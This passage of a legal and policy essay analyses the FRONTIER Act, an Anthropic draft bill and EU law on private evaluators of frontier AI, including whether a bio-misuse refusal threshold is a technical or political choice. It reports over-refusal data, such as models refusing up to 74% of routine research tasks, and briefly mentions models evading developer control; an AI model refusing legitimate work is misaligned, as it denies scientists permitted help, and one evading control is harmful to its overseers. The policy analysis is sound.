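The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the bill for licensing expert verifiers "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". Requiring companies to hire private experts also has a good precedent. Since the 1930s, federal law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have independent accountants certify their accounts. Courts do not treat those accountants as unlawful private regulators, although a refusal to certify can ruin a company.

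The comparison is limited because accountants check figures against detailed accounting rules that the SEC can override. A verification organisation decides whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of mass death, without comparable rules to apply. The Congressional Research Service notes that the private nondelegation doctrine may apply whenever the federal government assigns "governmental duties" to someone outside it, as well as when it grants powers. A challenger could argue that judging acceptable danger is such a duty. The sponsors could answer that the judgment binds nobody until a public official acts, which is a strong answer under the text as introduced.

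However, the Under Secretary could weaken it by regulation. The bill requires the Under Secretary to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action". If those rules made every recommendation of a verification organisation compulsory, a private body would set the developer's duties case by case. Congress should add a provision that no recommendation binds a developer until the Under Secretary has confirmed it.

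Updates to an organisation's tests raise the same problem as dynamic incorporation. The Under Secretary approves the plan when granting the licence, but the bill does not expressly require approval each time the organisation changes its benchmarks. An organisation could raise its pass mark under a clause in its plan that deals with keeping up with technology. Congress could require organisations to file material changes and wait for approval, with a faster procedure for urgent changes.

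The access rules are perhaps the most likely target for a lawsuit. A very large developer must give its verification organisation unredacted records and access to its staff and systems on request, or risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The federal Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, must sue before any penalty is imposed. In horseracing, by contrast, the Authority could issue its own subpoenas. But the developer's duty still arises from a private request, so Duncan's objection to private subpoenas might apply. The objection would be weaker if the Under Secretary issued a yearly access plan, or if penalties began only after an official had confirmed a disputed request.

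The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary without the Senate's consent, which the Constitution allows only for an inferior officer. The appointment is likely to be valid because the Secretary can probably supervise and dismiss the Under Secretary. But the bill gives the Under Secretary the power to make rules and does not state that the Secretary may reverse them. Adding one sentence stating that power would make the appointment much safer from constitutional challenge.

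Critics have concentrated on whether the system would work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". That would also be a legal problem, because the defence of the private verifiers depends on an official who can judge their plans. The essay also points out that the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress changed it.

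Industry has instead complained of too much oversight. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports objections to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft, from June. The bill gives the auditors, which are licensed verification organisations, quite generous protection from lawsuits. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue one only if it had caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, one disaster could bankrupt any verifier, and few would enter the market. But verifiers could not be sued for mere carelessness, so the threat of losing their licences would have to keep them careful.

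The bill would also displace state rules on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. If a court struck down the bill's verification system as unconstitutional after the state laws were displaced, very large developers might have no outside body judging whether their safeguards were adequate. Congress could provide for state laws on the same subject to apply again in that case.

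### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluation of AI companies, but it would give public officials much less control over the evaluators. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) explains that they would not need a licence and could certify themselves.

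| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate the largest developers' safeguards? | Organisations with a federal licence | Evaluators that register and certify themselves |
| Who chooses the tests? | Each organisation, in a plan the Under Secretary approves | Each evaluator |
| Can an agency set minimum standards? | Yes | No |
| Who can block a dangerous model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
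| How much weight does the agency's view carry in court? | The court upholds a final order unless it is arbitrary or unlawful | None, because the court decides "without deference" |

Both bills require a private evaluator to report an imminent catastrophic risk to Commerce within 72 hours. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

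The draft would probably survive a private nondelegation challenge more easily than the FRONTIER Act, because an evaluator could not stop a model and a judge would give the evaluator's opinion no special weight. But the doctrine exists mainly to protect people from private power, and here the greater danger is that evaluators would be too lenient. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, warned that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft would forbid payments that depended on an evaluation's result, but this would only partly solve the problem, because an evaluator known for being strict might still never get hired.

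Hadfield and Clark relied on the licence to prevent this. In their scheme, companies may choose among private regulators because the government removes those that fall below its standard. Anthropic's draft keeps this competition but drops the licence. The private nondelegation cases don't require dropping it, since courts are more willing to accept private participation when an agency has more control over it. The simplest fix would be to let Commerce license evaluators, approve their methods and replace evaluators that perform badly.

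The argument for going to court is better, because a judge would make it harder for a President to shut down a disfavoured company's model on the pretext of safety. Hashim, who is very critical of the draft, describes Anthropic as a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. The FRONTIER Act is weak here because, except on constitutional grounds, it bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. A developer could lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge considered whether the evidence was sound.

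But the draft would require the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that it does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Commerce would also have to prepare a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. In an emergency, a dangerous model could stay available for days while the government drafted its petition. Congress could instead let the Secretary halt the model at once and require a court to confirm the order within a few days, after weighing the harm of blocking the model against the harm of leaving it available.

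Anthropic described the draft as "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. As published, the draft would displace the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

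Together with the ban on federal standards, this would leave an unusual gap, because Commerce could not decide what counts as a safe model and the states could no longer require more of developers in the areas the draft covered. If most evaluators settled on a pass mark of 80% for the pathogen test, Congress would be the only public body that could raise it.

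## Whether a catastrophic-misuse line is a technical standard or a policy choice

A pass mark on a test of dangerous biology questions looks like a technical detail, comparable to the thickness of the insulation on a wire. Almost everyone opposes weapons that could kill thousands of people, so there is little dispute about the goal. Working out which kinds of help bring someone closer to such a weapon takes expert knowledge of biology and AI. Governments already leave many questions that need expertise to private standard-setters under light supervision, and on this view they can do the same with a catastrophic-misuse line.

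Much of this is right, but experts can only say what a line would achieve and what its drawbacks would be. Somebody still has to decide whether the result is worth those drawbacks.

### How far agreement on the goal goes

People can agree that biological weapons are wrong and still disagree about which research is too dangerous to help with. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days. The company could not be certain whether the people involved meant harm, and those in its case studies were working scientists. One case involved a grant application to use gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new abilities, to study how the chikungunya virus spreads and escapes immunity. Supporters of such research think it helps prepare for outbreaks, while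 critics think it creates the danger it studies. Whoever decides whether a model may help with the application has to favour one of these views.

People who share the goal may also disagree about how large a disaster the rule should prevent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws such as California's SB 53, covers the risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for much larger harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and leaves statutory definitions to separate documents. An attack that killed 500 people would count under the first definition but probably not the second, and no experiment could show which definition a government should adopt.

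### What developers measure and what they choose

The leading developers' frameworks word their thresholds for biological and chemical misuse differently. OpenAI's threshold for known threats is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, that is, help they could not have got otherwise. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to extra expected harm "at severe scale".

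| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What the developer compares it with | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known threats | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
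| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | An event as bad as COVID-19 or worse |
| Google, severe harm | People with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | "Severe", with no figure |

Researchers can measure part of this by comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. If 15% of the first group and 5% of the second produce a workable plan, the measured improvement is ten percentage points, but the study can't show whether that is "meaningful".

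*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it unclear whether an earlier OpenAI threshold meant enabling 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or all of them. Among a million people with the relevant background, the first reading would mean 100 people and the second would mean all one million.

The comparison point is also a choice, and it could decide whether a model crosses the threshold. A novice in the comparison group who may use an AI model from 2023 will do better than one who may use only the tools of 2021, so the model being tested will seem to add less. A fixed early date has the advantage of keeping the line in place as everyone's tools improve, while a later date shows more accurately what the tested model adds to the danger.

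The developers acknowledge that they use judgement. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a threshold, and releases it only if the remaining risk is "acceptable". Google says its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and speaks of "balancing safety with innovation". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the company explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's framework, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. A company has to use judgement in its own policy, but a standards body would not turn that judgement into a measurement by copying it into a rule for everyone.

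Google also considers what other companies have released. If another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This is partly sensible, because refusing a question doesn't stop someone who can get the answer elsewhere. But if an industry standard used the same reasoning, the least careful developer could lower the line for everyone else. Experts can find out what rival models will answer, but they have no special authority to decide whether a rival's carelessness justifies lowering the line.

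A small change of wording can move a threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old text focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new text focuses on whether a model could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it may have been, but a model that helped such a team without replacing a specialist might have crossed only the old threshold. If a statute had adopted whatever threshold the company currently used, the company would have changed the law by editing its own document.

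### Two settings for one filter

A hypothetical example shows the limits of measurement. A developer receives 10 million biology questions a month, 100 of them from people seeking a weapon. Its filter has two settings. Setting A blocks 90 of the 100 and refuses about 10,000 legitimate questions. Setting B blocks 99 but refuses about 100,000 legitimate questions.

Moving from setting A to setting B blocks nine more dangerous questions and refuses about 90,000 more legitimate ones, or about 10,000 for each extra dangerous question blocked. The averages are much lower, at about 111 legitimate questions refused per dangerous one blocked under A and about 1,010 under B, so B's average greatly understates how many refusals it takes to block the last nine.

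Even if engineers measured all these figures perfectly, they could not choose a setting without also knowing how much a wrongful refusal costs, how likely an answered question is to lead to an attack, and how bad the attack would be. Suppose each wrongful refusal wastes $5 of a scientist's time. Blocking one more dangerous question then costs about $50,000. If an attack would do $1 billion of damage, setting B is worth it as long as more than one in 20,000 of the extra dangerous questions it blocks would have led to an attack. If an attack would do $10 trillion of damage, the threshold falls to one in 200 million. Nobody has the data to tell whether the true probability is above or below either threshold. The calculation also measures both deaths and delayed research in dollars, which many people would reject.

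More evidence can still change a sensible person's mind. Someone who wants a weapon may ask the same question ten times in different words. If the attempts were independent, at least one would get through about 65% of the time under setting A and about 10% under setting B. This makes B much more attractive than the nine extra questions suggest. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and the developer could close the account after the first few. Experts can study how such people behave, but their findings don't determine how many refused scientists are too many.

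Real developers know less than the one in the example. They can't count the people seeking a weapon, because a scientist and an attacker may ask the same question. They also disagree about what counts as a wrongful refusal. SecureBio found that almost every model answered almost every harmless question on its test, and that even the most restrictive answered 75%. Cautious models mostly made wrongful refusals on questions close to dangerous subjects. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested models on 61 routine research tasks and 46 constructed threats, written by 14 specialists. When asked to carry out the tasks, models refused between 7% and 74% of the routine ones and between 1% and 62% of the threats. The two tests used different kinds of work, so the results don't contradict each other. But an industry body could make a strict filter appear to block little legitimate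 work by choosing a test full of easy, harmless questions.

Anthropic faced a similar choice when it released Claude Fable 5, a model that can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the filter and cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%.

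Better engineering can therefore ease the trade-off. An 85% cut would reduce the 100,000 refusals under setting B to 15,000. But Anthropic kept a safety margin in which the filter blocks questions that are very likely harmless, and it continued to divert professional work in virology and drug development. Someone has to decide how wide that margin should be, no matter how good the filter becomes.

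### The comparison with ordinary product safety

Defenders of private standards can reply that product standards settle trade-offs like this all the time. Smoke alarm standards, for example, specify how much smoke must set off the alarm. A more sensitive alarm catches more fires, but it also goes off when dinner burns, and some households then take out the battery. A private committee can choose the threshold and a city can adopt it without anyone suspecting a constitutional violation.

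In 1969 a private standards body set a workplace limit of 10 parts per million for benzene, a chemical that can cause leukaemia. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, made that limit law in 1971 and later tried to lower it to 1 part per million. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court set the lower limit aside because OSHA had not first found that exposure at the existing level posed a significant risk. The lead opinion left it to the agency to decide, in the first instance, what counted as significant.

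The case supports the defenders on private drafting, since a number set by a private body became federal law and the Court did not object to its origin. It supports them less on light supervision, because the justices treated the acceptable level of risk as something for a public agency to decide and justify.

AI might also differ from smoke alarms and solvents in the size of the possible harm. Fires happen every year, so a committee that sets alarm sensitivity too low will see the results and can correct it. If a committee draws the line for AI help with pandemic weapons in the wrong place, the first sign might be a pandemic. Because there are so few past cases to learn from, the decision depends more on judgement about how much risk to take. But the size of the harm alone doesn't rule out private standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American agency for civilian reactors, relies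 on a private engineering society's code for pressure vessels and piping, although it adopted its own goals in 1986 for how safe reactors should be. A similar division would suit AI well, with private bodies writing technical standards and a public agency deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Secrecy is a more practical difference. Anyone can buy a smoke alarm, test it and publish the result. Outsiders can't inspect a developer's filter in the same way, and nobody should publish a list of the questions that got past it. Anthropic's policy lets the company remove details from its public risk reports to protect public safety and trade secrets, among other reasons. These reasons are legitimate, but the missing details make it harder for outsiders to notice that a standard is too weak or serves the interests of those who wrote it. An official who can see the confidential evidence therefore matters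 more here than in most product regulation. Developers could still publish how many dangerous questions their filters miss and how many legitimate ones they refuse, because those totals would be of little help to an attacker.

The household that puts up with a noisy smoke alarm is usually the one it protects, whereas a strict AI filter protects everyone but hinders biologists and, eventually, harms patients. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have agreements with the company. This helps a large institute with a contract, but not a scientist working alone. If a private standard adopted the same approach, the body that wrote it would be deciding who may do certain kinds of science with the best tools.

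The comparison with product safety is a good argument for letting private bodies write tests and propose figures, but a poor one for letting them choose between settings A and B with little supervision.

### What follows in each legal system

American law doesn't require anyone to classify the line as technical or political. Private bodies have proposed securities and horseracing rules full of policy choices, and courts have upheld those arrangements because an agency had final authority over the rules. A statute must also give the agency an intelligible principle, but the principle doesn't have to be precise. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court upheld a law that told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air-quality standards that were "requisite to protect the public health". The Court said that Congress did not have to specify how much harm was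 too much. Congress could similarly tell an AI office to limit help with biological weapons without unduly burdening legitimate research, and let the office decide where to draw the line.

The office would have to make that choice itself. The telephone decision might let it approve a private proposal easily, but it would still have to give reasons for the rule, and citing the industry body's recommendation of setting B wouldn't explain why blocking one more question is worth 10,000 refusals. To make a real decision more likely, Congress could require the industry body to submit several settings, with the measured results of each, instead of a single recommendation. The office should also test a sample of the questions itself, because a body that prefers setting B could leave out a good compromise or label difficult questions as dangerous.

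The classification matters much more in European law, because choosing how much research to give up for a small reduction in risk looks like the wide policy discretion that *Meroni* denies to outside bodies. The Court of Justice accepted some judgement about risk in the short-selling case, but there a public agency was acting under conditions that the legislature had set. A private committee guided only by a vague statute would have a much weaker claim to exercise such judgement.

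The Commission could narrow the committee's discretion when it requested a standard. The request should set both the minimum share of dangerous questions that a model must refuse and the maximum share of legitimate questions that it may refuse. If the request only required models to refuse 95% of dangerous questions, a model that refused every biology question would pass, and the committee would still decide how much the rule hindered scientific research. The request should also state which users and which level of harm the rule covers. The committee could then work out how to measure both shares. If no existing filter could meet both limits, the committee should report that to the Commission instead of quietly relaxing one of them.

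Some of these choices may be too important even for the Commission to make. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint", although the law can limit that freedom for good reasons. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case about border patrols at sea, the Court of Justice held that the EU legislature must be involved in making rules that allow serious interference with people's rights. Refusing to answer someone's question interferes with their rights far less than searching their boat, but a binding rule that closed whole fields of virology to AI assistance would affect many scientists for years. Parliament and the Council would be wise to authorise such a rule expressly.

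Flexible rules, which developers tend to prefer, are the hardest to delegate in Europe. Anthropic has found lists of required controls too rigid for future models, and now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models are safe. It suggests that standards organisations or auditors might review these arguments under voluntary schemes. That is fine while the schemes remain voluntary, but if the law allowed a release only after a private reviewer found the argument strong enough, the reviewer would have very wide discretion. A fixed test leaves the private body much less to decide, though it may be cruder and go out of date sooner.

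The table applies these limits to a privately drafted line that requires setting B. It covers the main conditions on delegation and a few closely related rules, but not every possible ground for challenging the line.

| Legal form | Condition in US federal law | Condition in EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary adoption | No delegation problem, but antitrust law applies | No delegation problem, but competition law applies |
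| Contract or procurement condition | The condition concerns what the government is buying | The condition relates to the contract, and bidders may offer equivalent safeguards |
| Duty to keep one's own published rule | A statute creates the duty, and each developer's rule binds only that developer | The same, and regulators do not treat one developer's rule as binding on others |
| Safe harbour or presumption | Congress or an agency chooses a fixed edition, and developers may show due care in other ways | Public institutions set the acceptable risk, the Commission reviews the text before citing it, and other ways to comply remain open |
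| Incorporation by reference | An agency with power over the subject adopts one edition, normally after public comment | The legislature settles the essential policy, a public institution adopts one edition, and the Official Journal publishes any text that is to bind the general public |
| Private proposal that an agency approves | Congress gives an intelligible principle, and the agency decides on each proposal and can reject or rewrite it | A public institution with power over the subject assesses the policy choices and adopts them as its own |
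| Private rule that binds others with no public decision | Almost certainly unlawful | Unlawful for a choice like this, because an outside body may exercise only clearly defined executive powers under supervision |
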